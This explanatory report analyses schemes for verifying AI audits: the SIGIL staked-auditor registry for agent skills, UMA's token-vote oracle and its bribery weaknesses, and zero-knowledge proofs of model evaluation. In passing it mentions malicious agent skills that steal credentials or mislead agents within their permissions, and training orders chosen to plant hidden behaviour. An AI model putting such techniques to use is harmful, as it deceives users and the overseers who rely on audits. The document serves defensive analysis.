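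No auditor in the simulation could reach full reputation either. An auditor who never made a mistake gained 15 points in a quarter of the rounds, an average of 3.75 per round, and lost 0.5% of their reputation each round. The gains and losses balance at a reputation of 750, close to the simulated result. With these settings, an auditor would need to be right about 84% of the time to break even in the long run. That may be a reasonable standard, but it's much stricter than the 67% required at full reputation.

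### When honesty pays

Shen and colleagues also prove that honest auditing is the only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. They consider one auditor and one developer who may offer a bribe, *B*. An honest vote earns the auditor a reward, while a dishonest vote for a malicious skill earns *B* − 2*R*, so honesty pays better if *B* is less than 2*R*. The proof is correct, but it depends on three assumptions that an attacker would try to break.

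The proof assumes that the other 19 auditors are honest, so the one dishonest vote never changes the result. The calculation also leaves out the developer's gain from getting a malicious skill approved. Approving everything can also be an equilibrium. If the other auditors approved every skill without looking, the only honest auditor would lose 2*R* for voting against a malicious one. On a panel of five at full reputation, joining the others would leave that auditor better off unless the chance of later exposure was above about 58%.

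The assumption about bribes is weaker still. Shen and colleagues reason that a rational briber would pay less than the penalty, but a briber's limit depends on what the approval is worth. The most expensive auditing tool they measured used about 2.8% of the monthly allowance of a $20 AI subscription per skill, which is worth 56 cents. If *R* were 56 cents, each auditor would risk a fine of $1.12. On a panel of five auditors with equal reputations, three could approve a skill, and their fines would total $3.36 if someone exposed them. Stolen cloud credentials can be worth far more than that. The penalty should therefore not be based on the price of an audit, but has to meet the same condition as a developer's bond. A briber could also make payment conditional on the result of the vote, which complicates the calculation.

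The third assumption is that the majority's verdict is correct. Skill scanners disagree too often for that to be a safe assumption. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills from the marketplace ClawHub and found disagreement on 23,702. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 82% of the skills flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by only one. If most auditors used scanners that missed the same problems, an auditor with a better method would lose money for reporting them, so the safest way to earn rewards would be to use the most popular scanner.

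### Auditors who collude

In another simulation, 20 auditors voted over 100 rounds, and between 20% and 40% of them colluded. Reputation changes and slashing made the verdicts more accurate at every level of collusion, and Shen and colleagues conclude that SIGIL can tolerate up to 40% malicious auditors.

Much of the protection comes from giving new accounts little weight. In a separate test, attackers who started with a tenth of the maximum reputation made up 40% of the auditors, but they got a malicious skill approved only 0.84% of the time. Patient attackers could do better by first building up their reputations with honest work, for which they would also be paid. If all 20 auditors have equal reputations and the contract draws a panel of five at random, four colluders have a 3% chance of getting the three seats they need, six have a 13% chance and eight have a 30% chance.

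SIGIL's published procedure may make collusion easier than this, because auditors claim jobs themselves. A developer with five auditor accounts could submit a malicious skill and try to fill the whole panel before anyone else responds. The other auditors would then have no vote on that skill, even if nearly all of them were honest. Drawing the panel at random from volunteers would be an important improvement.

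### The accuracy tests

Shen and colleagues tested the auditing methods on 1,079 real skills, of which they labelled 779 malicious and 300 harmless. They used six tools instead of live auditors, gave each tool an equal vote and approved a skill if at least four tools rated it safe.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious skills approved | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tools combined | 97.6% | 1.5% (about 12) | 4.5% (about 14) |
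| SkillScan, the best single tool | 96.0% | 5.7% (about 44) | None |

The combination caught more malicious skills but raised some false alarms. That is a good trade if a stolen password is much worse than a delayed skill, but it is less impressive than it looks from the accuracy figures. A live panel may also have only five members. When the researchers tested every possible panel of five of their tools, with three votes needed for approval, accuracy averaged 95.8%, slightly below SkillScan's, and the panels approved 5.0% of malicious skills.

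The voting threshold seems to matter at least as much as the number of tools. Panels that required 60% of the votes rejected 2.3% of harmless skills, and the six-tool panel, which required 67%, rejected 4.5%. A four-tool panel that required 75% rejected 21.7%.

The test set probably contained a far higher proportion of malicious skills than most marketplaces do. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%, and may have missed others. At the other extreme, *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace. The table applies the measured error rates to 10,000 skills.

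| Share that is malicious | Malicious skills approved by the six tools | Harmless skills rejected by the six tools | Malicious skills approved by SkillScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (the test set) | 107 | 126 | 412 |
| 20% | 30 | 362 | 114 |
| 0.16% | Fewer than 1 | 451 | About 1 |

At the lowest rate, the six tools would reject about 450 harmless skills and catch, on average, less than one more malicious skill than SkillScan. SkillScan might reject some harmless skills too, since no false alarms among 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. An auditor who approved everything unread would agree with a correct majority 99.8% of the time, well above even a newcomer's break-even point. TRUST's remedy of planting known errors would help here too.

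The labels are also uncertain. Reviewers made the final decisions by hand using written rules, but automated scanners had helped select the candidates, and some of the tools under test were also scanners. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are therefore not fully independent and that the results may not apply to other collections of skills.

Tests elsewhere give good reason for caution. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tried several detectors on skills from sources held out of training, and none combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. One caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised detection to 85%, but the scanner then flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills. *MalSkillBench*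 (2026) found that 703 malicious skills from ClawHub came mostly from a few large campaigns. A tool can therefore score well on marketplace skills by recognising those campaigns and still miss a new kind of attack.

SIGIL's results against changes after approval are stronger because they depend on hashes. In tests, the loader blocked all 250 altered versions of 50 approved skills when they replaced the approved files on a user's computer. The auditing tools rejected 95.1% of the altered versions when researchers submitted them as updates. In a test with 33 malicious skills, the permission check stopped 90.2% of attacks that used several skills together, but it can't detect skills that mislead an agent while staying within their shared permissions.

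### Four places to keep the registry

Shen and colleagues built the registry on four storage systems, two of which are not blockchains. They loaded skills 100 times from each.

| Storage system | Type | Mean loading time | 95% of loads finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| immudb | Database that makes tampering detectable | 51.7 ms | 98.1 ms |
| Tessera | Transparency log | 65.8 ms | 138.3 ms |
| Ethereum Sepolia | Public test blockchain | 80.1 ms | 86.0 ms |
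| Solana | Public blockchain | 157.6 ms | 223.4 ms |

All four are fast enough, since an agent usually takes seconds to finish a task. The loader's checks took less than half a millisecond for a typical skill, so fetching the record took almost all the time. Ethereum Sepolia was slower than the database on average but more consistent.

These figures are little help in estimating what SIGIL would cost to run. The loader reads a record by fetching a copy from one computer, without the transaction fee or network-wide agreement that writing requires. Shen and colleagues don't report the cost of writing, and fees on Sepolia would be a poor guide because its coins have no real value.

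One audit with five auditors needs about 12 transactions: the submission, five claims, five verdicts and a final settlement. At 5.5 cents each, the typical fee for an ERC-8004 rating on Ethereum, they would cost roughly 66 cents, slightly more than the most expensive auditing tool. Storing the skill's full text in a contract would add much more. The median harmless skill in the test set was 13,395 bytes, which would take about 400 times as much gas to store as a simple payment uses, at Ethereum's long-standing rate of 20,000 gas per 32 bytes. Storing only the hash would avoid most of this cost.

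### Which parts need a blockchain

Shen and colleagues accept that the registry doesn't need a blockchain. A tamper-evident database or a transparency log could hold the approved hashes, and the loader would check them the same way. This concession matters because the link between the audited skill and the loaded skill is SIGIL's main contribution and the best-supported part of the paper.

The SIGIL paper argues that staking, voting and slashing still need a blockchain, so that contracts can apply the rules without a central administrator. "Need" seems too strong, because a marketplace could hold the deposits in an ordinary bank account, publish the auditors' signed votes in a log and pay them by a fixed formula. Auditors would then have to trust the marketplace not to keep their money or ignore the formula. A smart contract removes that risk, which could matter if several competing marketplaces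 shared one group of auditors and none would let a rival hold the funds.

Users would still have to trust other people. The AI provider controls the loader and could bypass it, the auditors decide what counts as malicious, and SIGIL's members vote on the size of rewards and penalties. If a single AI provider ran both the marketplace and the loader, moving the deposits to a blockchain would protect the auditors from the provider but do little for users.

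### From small packages to whole models

The hash check could work well for models that people run on their own computers. A hospital that downloads an open model could use a loader that compares the hash of the weights with an auditor's record before starting the model. At two gigabytes per second, hashing even a one-terabyte model would take only a little over eight minutes, and the hospital would need to do it only when loading the model. The record would also have to cover the standing instructions and filters.

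SIGIL's approach is harder to apply to commercial models on a company's servers, because it assumes that the AI provider runs the loader honestly and that the skill's developer may be the attacker. With a commercial model, the provider and the developer are usually the same company, so outsiders would have to trust the company under audit to check itself. To avoid this, they would need hardware attestation or other evidence that the loader had run and had loaded the approved weights.

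The staked vote is even less suited to large models. Five auditors can check a skill for a few dollars, but Brundage and colleagues' estimate implies that five basic audits of a frontier model would cost at least $1.5 million, and a major update would require new ones. SIGIL's fine is twice the reward, so an auditor paid $500,000 would be fined $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million bond needed in the earlier example of an auditor hoping for more work from its client. An auditor would also need at least 60 successful approvals to reach full reputation, which could take decades for a firm that completes a few audits a year.

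It's also easier to prove that a skill is malicious than that a model is unsafe. Investigators can run a skill and watch it send a password to a stranger. After an accident involving a model, people may reasonably disagree about whether the auditor missed something, whether the developer changed the filters, or whether the risk was acceptable, so an auditor could lose a large deposit because a second panel had a different opinion.

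*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) proposes a narrower check that might be easier to apply to AI safety claims. Its registry accepts a model's weights together with a claim about what the model can do. An AI agent then loads the weights in an isolated environment, runs a declared set of tests and signs a report on whether the results match the claim. This could catch a false test score if the developer is willing to hand over the weights. It would not help if the declared tests were poor or the developer had trained the model on them.

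## UMA and Polymarket: deciding disputed facts by token vote

TRUST and SIGIL both reward auditors for agreeing with each other, but their designers have tested them only in simulations and small experiments. UMA, a service on Ethereum and other blockchains, uses a similar reward with real money at stake. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections. Polymarket's smart contracts hold the bettors' money and pay the winners, and UMA is the oracle that supplies the outcome of each event.

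### From a proposed answer to a vote

UMA is an *optimistic oracle*, which means that it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. On Polymarket, the process works roughly like this:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. The answer can be "yes", "no", an even split or "too early".
2. For a set period, between two hours and two days, others can challenge the answer by putting up an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
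3. The first challenge cancels the proposal, and the question starts again.
4. If someone challenges the next answer too, the question can go to a vote among people who have staked UMA tokens. Their votes count in proportion to their stake. They vote by commit-and-reveal, and an answer needs 65% to win.
5. A proposer whose answer loses forfeits the bond. Voters who chose the winning answer earn rewards, and those who chose another lose part of their stake.

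The proposer's reward is only $2, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, so someone with no bet on the outcome should propose an answer only if they are more than 99.7% sure of keeping the $750 bond. But a proposer with a large bet could gain much more than $750 if nobody challenges a wrong answer.

Few of the answers proposed on Polymarket are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's history from blockchain records and counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.5% and the length of a vote at 48 to 96 hours. Many of the votes are easy to decide. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that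 someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

### The Ukraine minerals market

By late March 2025, people had traded about $7 million on Polymarket over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. Negotiators were reportedly working on a deal, but nobody had signed one. The right answer was "too early", because almost a week remained before the deadline. Someone nevertheless proposed "yes", others challenged the answer, and UMA's voters upheld it. The market's estimate of the chance of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, as Malwa (2025) reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*.

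Many users blamed one large holder of UMA tokens, though reports differ on how many tokens that holder controlled. Cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identified BornTooLate.eth, an account with about 1.3 million tokens that was one of the five largest stakers. Buying that many tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and the account had started over a year earlier. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a claim that one person used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes.

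Even 25% is far short of the 65% that UMA requires. If both figures are right, more than half of the remaining votes must have gone to "yes". Those voters may have misread the rules, had bets of their own, or expected "yes" to win.

The biggest winner made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000, so buying $2 million of tokens just for this market would have made little sense. But the holder could keep the tokens and use them in later votes.

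Polymarket admitted that the result went against "the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". It stood by UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. They were right in a narrow sense, because under UMA's rules the correct answer is whichever one wins the vote. Liu and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of the design. If a majority votes for a false answer, UMA has no independent check, and it penalises the voters who told the truth.

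### Later disputes and changes to the rules

The largest disputes since then have mostly been about what a question meant. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* describes a market of more than $240 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The rules required a "consensus of credible reporting". Several major news organisations described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit or something close to one, but after two disputes the final answer was "no".

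In December 2025, UMA's voters had to decide whether Polymarket's US platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a small group of testers. Traders had bet more than $59 million on the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). By mid-June 2026, a $345 million market on an Iran peace deal was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. Liu and colleagues mention another 2026 market, on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale only after it, and traders sued when the market resolved to "no".

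The people who decide these disputes often have money on the result. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* describes a Bloomberg analysis which found that, of more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years, nine held half the voting power. One person can own several addresses, so the real concentration could be higher.

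Polymarket and UMA have changed who may propose answers more than who decides disputes. In a newer version of the oracle, a question can have a list of approved proposers, although Nechepurenko notes that Polymarket's help page still described proposing as open to anyone. The list should reduce careless proposals, but it wouldn't stop a large token holder from swinging a vote. OpenZeppelin, a security company, audited a more recent UMA contract in which an approved account opens each question and chooses the bond and challenge period within set limits. Disputed answers still go to the token holders. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, promised governance reforms but has paused them, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*.

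Polymarket also clarifies its rules after a question opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifying early is much better than leaving voters to guess, but it gives the company considerable influence over what counts as "yes".

### Paying people to predict each other

The theory behind UMA's rewards comes from coordination games. Suppose each voter earns *P* for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. If a voter thinks the majority will choose the true answer with probability *s*, voting for the truth pays *sP* on average and voting for the false answer pays (1 − *s*)*P*. Voting for the truth pays more only if *s* is above one half. The voter's own opinion about the facts matters only as a clue to how others will vote.

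The case for this system is that the truth is usually the easiest answer to coordinate on. Strangers voting in secret can't easily agree on a lie, because there are many possible lies and nobody knows which one the others will pick. If the question is who won a football match, everyone can look up the result and expect the others to do the same. Each voter then has a reason to vote honestly, even if they aren't especially virtuous.

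This argument weakens when the evidence is unclear or the voters can talk to each other. UMA hides votes until the reveal, but voters discuss disputes beforehand. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them "thrashing it out in an online chatroom". A large holder who announces a vote there gives everyone else a reason to follow. If someone with 25% of the votes is certain to vote "yes", then "yes" needs only 53% of the remaining votes to reach the threshold. A voter who knows that "yes" is false might then choose it to avoid a penalty, as auditors might under SIGIL.

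### A bribe that may cost nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a bribe that exploits these rewards, crediting the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The briber promises to pay people who vote for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. The payment is *P* + ε, where *P* is the normal reward and ε is a small extra amount.

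Suppose 101 people, with one vote each, decide whether an AI developer published an audit report on time. The developer did not, so the true answer is "no". The reward for matching the majority is $100, and the briber offers $101.

| Vote | If "no" wins | If "yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (true) | $100 | $0 |
| "Yes" (false), without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| "Yes" (false), with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

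Voting "yes" now pays more, whichever answer a voter expects to win. If everyone reasons this way, "yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the briber compensates them if it fails.

Voters have to believe the promise, and a smart contract can make it credible by holding the money and paying out automatically. UMA's hidden voting doesn't prevent this, because the votes become public at the reveal. The briber needs at most $5,050, enough for 50 payments of $101, because it owes nothing if 51 or more of the 101 people vote "yes".

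The table leaves out the case where a voter's own vote decides the result. If the other 100 people split evenly, this voter earns $100 either way, because their choice becomes the majority answer. In theory, 51 people could therefore keep voting "no" while the other 50 collected the bribe. Buterin considers a similar plan, in which voters deliberately split so that the true answer narrowly wins and the briber has to pay. But each "no" voter would do at least as well by switching, and better if they were wrong about the exact split, so the arrangement would probably not last.

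Real voters may be harder to bribe than this, because some care about the truth and UMA token holders could lose money if a scandal lowered the tokens' value. Buterin observes that Bitcoin mining has a similar weakness in theory and has survived anyway. That is somewhat reassuring, but a single disputed audit might attract much less public attention than an attack on Bitcoin.

### Deposits, appeals and splitting the token

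The simplest defence is to make voters put down a large deposit, which they lose if they vote with the minority. With a $10,000 deposit in the example, the briber would have to offer each person $10,101, to cover the lost deposit as well as the reward, and would need to have $505,050 available. Buterin prefers a version by the economist Paul Sztorc in which the minority loses more the closer the vote is. In both versions a successful bribe still costs the briber nothing, so deposits only exclude attackers who can't raise the money. They also increase the losses of honest voters who end up in the minority.

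Another option is to allow appeals, in which a later round of voting decides who deserved the rewards in the earlier one. This is meant to force a briber to corrupt every round, but Buterin points out that an attacker could pay to corrupt only one distant round. If voters expected that round to reward the false answer, they would have a reason to vote for that answer in every earlier round.

Kleros, a court on Ethereum for disputes between users of smart contracts, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token and rewards those who vote with the majority. Each appeal more than doubles the jury, for example from 3 people to 7 and then 15. If colluders hold 40% of the stake and everyone else votes correctly, their chance of a majority falls from 35% to 29% and then 21%. Appeals help against a corrupt minority, but a briber can make the same offer to every juror, and a larger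 jury mainly increases the money the briber must have available.

Augur, another prediction market, has a more drastic last resort. It splits its token into competing versions, one for each answer, and every holder must choose one. If users then abandon the version that supports the false answer, the attackers' tokens become worthless, however many votes they had. A split is very disruptive, so it makes sense only for exceptional disputes, and it works only if users can recognise the false answer themselves.

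Liu and colleagues propose to keep the token vote but let anyone appeal to a trusted reviewer afterwards. The reviewer could not reverse the payout, but could slash everyone who had voted for a false answer and compensate the victims. For this to deter an attack, the stake behind a vote must be at least

*r* = π/α,

where π is the most that an attacker could gain and α is the share of votes needed to win. With π at $6.5 million and α at 0.65, voters would have to stake $10 million.

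They compared this requirement with UMA's actual stakes in 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions. In 24 of them, or under 1%, the possible gain was greater than the value of the stake needed to control the vote. Those questions involved a lot of money. For the others, the proposed scheme looks cheap. In 99% of cases, a reward of about $480 or less would attract enough voters, even if checking the answer cost each of them $4 on average, equivalent to 20 minutes' work. Token voting was supposed to avoid the need for a reviewer whom everyone trusts to recognise a false answer, but the proposal still needs one.

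### Two questions about an AI audit

Suppose a smart contract holds a developer's bond and submits the question "Did the company publish the full audit report by 1 March?" to UMA. This question suits a token vote because anyone can check the company's website in a few minutes and archived copies can later confirm the answer, so voters can reasonably expect each other to vote truthfully.

The question's wording still needs care, because the company might put the report behind a login, publish it with half the text missing, or post it on time and delete it the next day. Each could cause a dispute like the one over whether Polymarket's US platform was "live". A better question would name the web address and the hash of the expected file, and state how long the report must remain available. The contract should also reject any answer submitted before the deadline, which would prevent the most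 common type of dispute. If recording the report's hash by 1 March were enough, the contract wouldn't need a vote.

Even an easy question is unsafe if the bond is too large. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the Ukraine vote, controlling 65% would have taken 13 million, ten times what BornTooLate.eth held. At the same price per token, they would have cost a little over $20 million. Buying so many would push up the price, and the tokens might lose value after an obvious fraud. But a developer about to lose a $100 million bond, as in the earlier example, might still find it cheaper to buy the vote. By Liu and colleagues' formula, securing that bond would take about $154 million in stake.

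"Was the model safe?" is a much worse question for a vote, because no later event will settle it for everyone. Even an accident could leave the answer in dispute, and a year without accidents could mean that the model was safe, that the company's filters worked, or that nobody had yet tried to misuse it.

Most voters would also have no access to the model or the confidential evidence. To predict the majority, they would rely on public information such as the report's summary, the company's statement and press coverage, so the vote would mostly measure the auditor's reputation. A voter with private evidence of a dangerous flaw would expect to lose money by voting accordingly, unless they could publish it and persuade the others in time. Checking the answer properly could mean repeating the whole audit, which would cost far more than $4. Liu and colleagues exclude questions without a single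 correct answer from their model because such questions provide no objective basis for slashing anyone.

A contract could instead depend on a narrower question, such as whether a panel of experts named in advance has published a finding that the auditor missed a serious flaw. UMA's voters could answer this about as reliably as the question about the report. But they would only be passing on the panel's decision, so the developer and the auditor would have to trust the panel, and the panel could just as well sign its decision and send it to the contract directly.

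## ZkAudit: proving an audit result without showing the model

A computer can answer some questions about a model without a token vote or a panel of experts. For example, anyone with the model's weights could count how many of 100 test questions it answers correctly. But developers of commercial models keep their weights secret, so outsiders have to trust the developer or an auditor with access. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer can instead run the test itself and publish a file that shows the result is correct without revealing the weights.

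*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, a system that uses such proofs to let outsiders query a model and its training data while both stay secret.

### Prover, verifier and secret input

A zero-knowledge proof involves a *prover*, here the developer, and a *verifier*, who can be anyone. The prover makes a public statement, such as "I have weights with this hash, and a model with these weights answers 83 of these 100 questions correctly." The weights are the secret input that makes the statement true. The prover's software uses the statement and the weights to produce a proof, and the verifier's software needs only the statement and the proof to check the claim.

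*Soundness* means that nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement. If the real score is 82, the developer can't prove that it is 83. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof about the secret input beyond what the statement already reveals. ZkAudit uses a type of proof called a zk-SNARK, which is also short and can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover.

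A short proof can cover a very long computation because two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. The prover's software encodes the computation as polynomials, so that a false step anywhere makes two of them differ. It then compares them at a random point that the prover can't choose. If the degree is a million and there are 2^124 possible points, a false step would escape detection less than once in 10^31 attempts. Real systems combine many checks like this and use random numbers to mask the secret values.

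ZkAudit's proofs also need shared parameters made from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew all those numbers could forge proofs. ZkAudit can use parameters that more than 75 participants helped create, which are secure if at least one participant deleted their number.

### A neural network as equations

To prove what a neural network computed, the developer's software lays out the entire calculation in a grid of whole numbers. ZkAudit allows three kinds of rule about the grid: two cells must be equal, some cells in a row must match an entry in a fixed table, or the cells in a row must satisfy a polynomial equation.

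Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. With two inputs and two weights, a row contains *x*₁, *x*₂, *w*₁, *w*₂ and the result *z*, and the rule is

*z* − *x*₁*w*₁ − *x*₂*w*₂ = 0.

The network then often replaces negative results with zero. For this step, a table lists every permitted input with its output, such as (5, 5) and (−3, 0). Equality rules pass the results to the next layer.

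Weights are usually fractions, so the software multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds them. With a factor of 1,000, for example, 0.37 becomes 370 and 0.26 becomes 260. Their product is 96,200, which the software must divide by 1,000 and round to 96. The grid has no rule for division, so ZkAudit checks the answer with multiplication instead:

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, where 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

Here *a* is the number to divide, *c* is the divisor, *b* is the rounded answer and *r* is a remainder. In the example, 193,400 = 2,000*b* + *r*. An answer of 96 leaves a remainder of 1,400, which the rule allows. An answer of 97 would need a remainder of −600, and 95 would need 3,400, so the developer can't claim either. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded down instead of to the nearest number, the accuracy of one image model fell by 11.3 percentage points.

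The equations can be subtly wrong even if the proof system is sound. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for language models that uses the prime 2,130,706,433, so a total of 2,130,706,438 looks the same as 5. Unless the equations keep every number small enough, a dishonest prover could change the calculation and still pass.

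### From training data to an audit answer

ZkAudit has two stages. In the first, the developer proves how it trained the model:

1. It hashes each training example and publishes the hashes in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the examples. If the developer could choose the order, it might use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. It trains the model and proves each step. The proof shows that the new weights follow from the old weights and that batch of examples.
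4. It publishes the proofs and a hash of the final weights, with a random number added to prevent guessing, as in commit-and-reveal.

In the second stage, an outsider sends the developer a question written as a program. A photographer, for instance, could send a program that compares every training image with one of her pictures. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof. The proof also recomputes the hash of the weights, so the developer can't substitute a different model for the audit.

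The developer can refuse to answer an audit, and would have good reason to if the audit program printed out its training data. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and can't detect whether someone has planted harmful examples in the data. If training starts from an existing public model, the proof covers only the later training. A photographer could then learn that her picture was not used in the later training, but not whether it was used to train the original model.

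### What ZkAudit cost in 2024

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a simple film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision they timed and 328 seconds at the highest. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, proving one training pass over 1,020 flower images would take about 93 hours on one rented machine.

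| Audit question | Work involved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? (to within 5 percentage points) | Compare it with 600 random samples | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | Compare it with 14,979 random samples | $10.59 |
| Does any training image closely resemble a copyrighted one? | Compare features of 1,020 images | $108 |
| How would recommendations change with different inputs or settings? | Train the recommender twice | $8,456 |

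The sample sizes in the first two rows are enough for 90% confidence. The costs of proving whole training runs are estimates, because the researchers trained the models in full but only calculated what the proofs would have cost. Accuracy on the three image datasets was at most 0.7 points below that of ordinary training.

The ZkAudit paper compares its $8,456 audit with the average of $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. The comparison isn't very informative, because the financial audit covers a huge company and ZkAudit's covers a tiny model that recommends films.

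### Proving a test score

A developer can prove a test score without proving how it trained the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for many types of model. The tool converts the model into equations, runs it on a test set and, for each answer, makes a proof that includes the hash of the model's weights. The developer then publishes the proofs together. Later, a customer can ask for a proof that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash.

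The developer can publish every answer or use a further proof to reveal only the total score. Publishing every answer lets outsiders look for other problems. They might find that a face recognition model with a good average score does badly on some groups. But competitors could also train their own models on the published answers.

Generating these proofs was extremely slow for language models in 2024. A version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters (weights) took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to prove. A language model writes a reply one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, and South and colleagues needed a separate proof for each token. Tests that involve more than the model's own output need further proofs. For example, if the test asks the model to write a program, the developer must also prove what happened when it ran, and if a second AI model grades the answers, the developer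 must prove the grading.

### Costs for language models in 2025 and 2026

Proving has become much faster since then. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the 2024 system zkLLM could prove a 13-billion-parameter model's work on 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that proves the older language model GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Even so, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models in February 2026 (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

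That judgement was out of date by November, when Anthropic released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the system, which can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 401 billion parameters, while hiding the weights. Solberg, who developed the competing system Sable, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip.

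The table compares these results with two others. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reran zkLLM on a smaller model. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proved only a sample of a larger model's calculation.

| Model and source of the result | Parameters | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Weights stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (South and colleagues) | 250,000 | 1 token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | Yes |
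| Llama-2-7B (zkLLM) | 7 billion | One complete run | 388 s | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Llama-2-70B (Lim and Yong) | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | Not guaranteed |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Sable) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | Not guaranteed |
| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average | 18.8 MB | Yes |

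The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable. Checking a proof took between 2 and 46 seconds for the first four models. FlashProve's figure is also less impressive than it looks, because by default each proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard.

Test scores are now fairly cheap to prove for open models. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 questions of that length would cost $640 and take one chip about 11 days. But each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that around 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. Tests in which an AI agent works for hours would be much harder to prove, since they involve far more text and the longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens.

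Leading closed developers generally don't publish their models' sizes, so it is hard to say how far FlashProve is from the frontier. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, roughly twice as many as Maverick uses. Size alone therefore no longer seems to rule out proving large models.

The systems in the table produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, but companies normally serve a version that uses fractions, and the two don't always agree. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a sample of text, and FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two samples. Scores on standard tests may barely change, though. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.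 A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers, but would have to accept any loss of quality.

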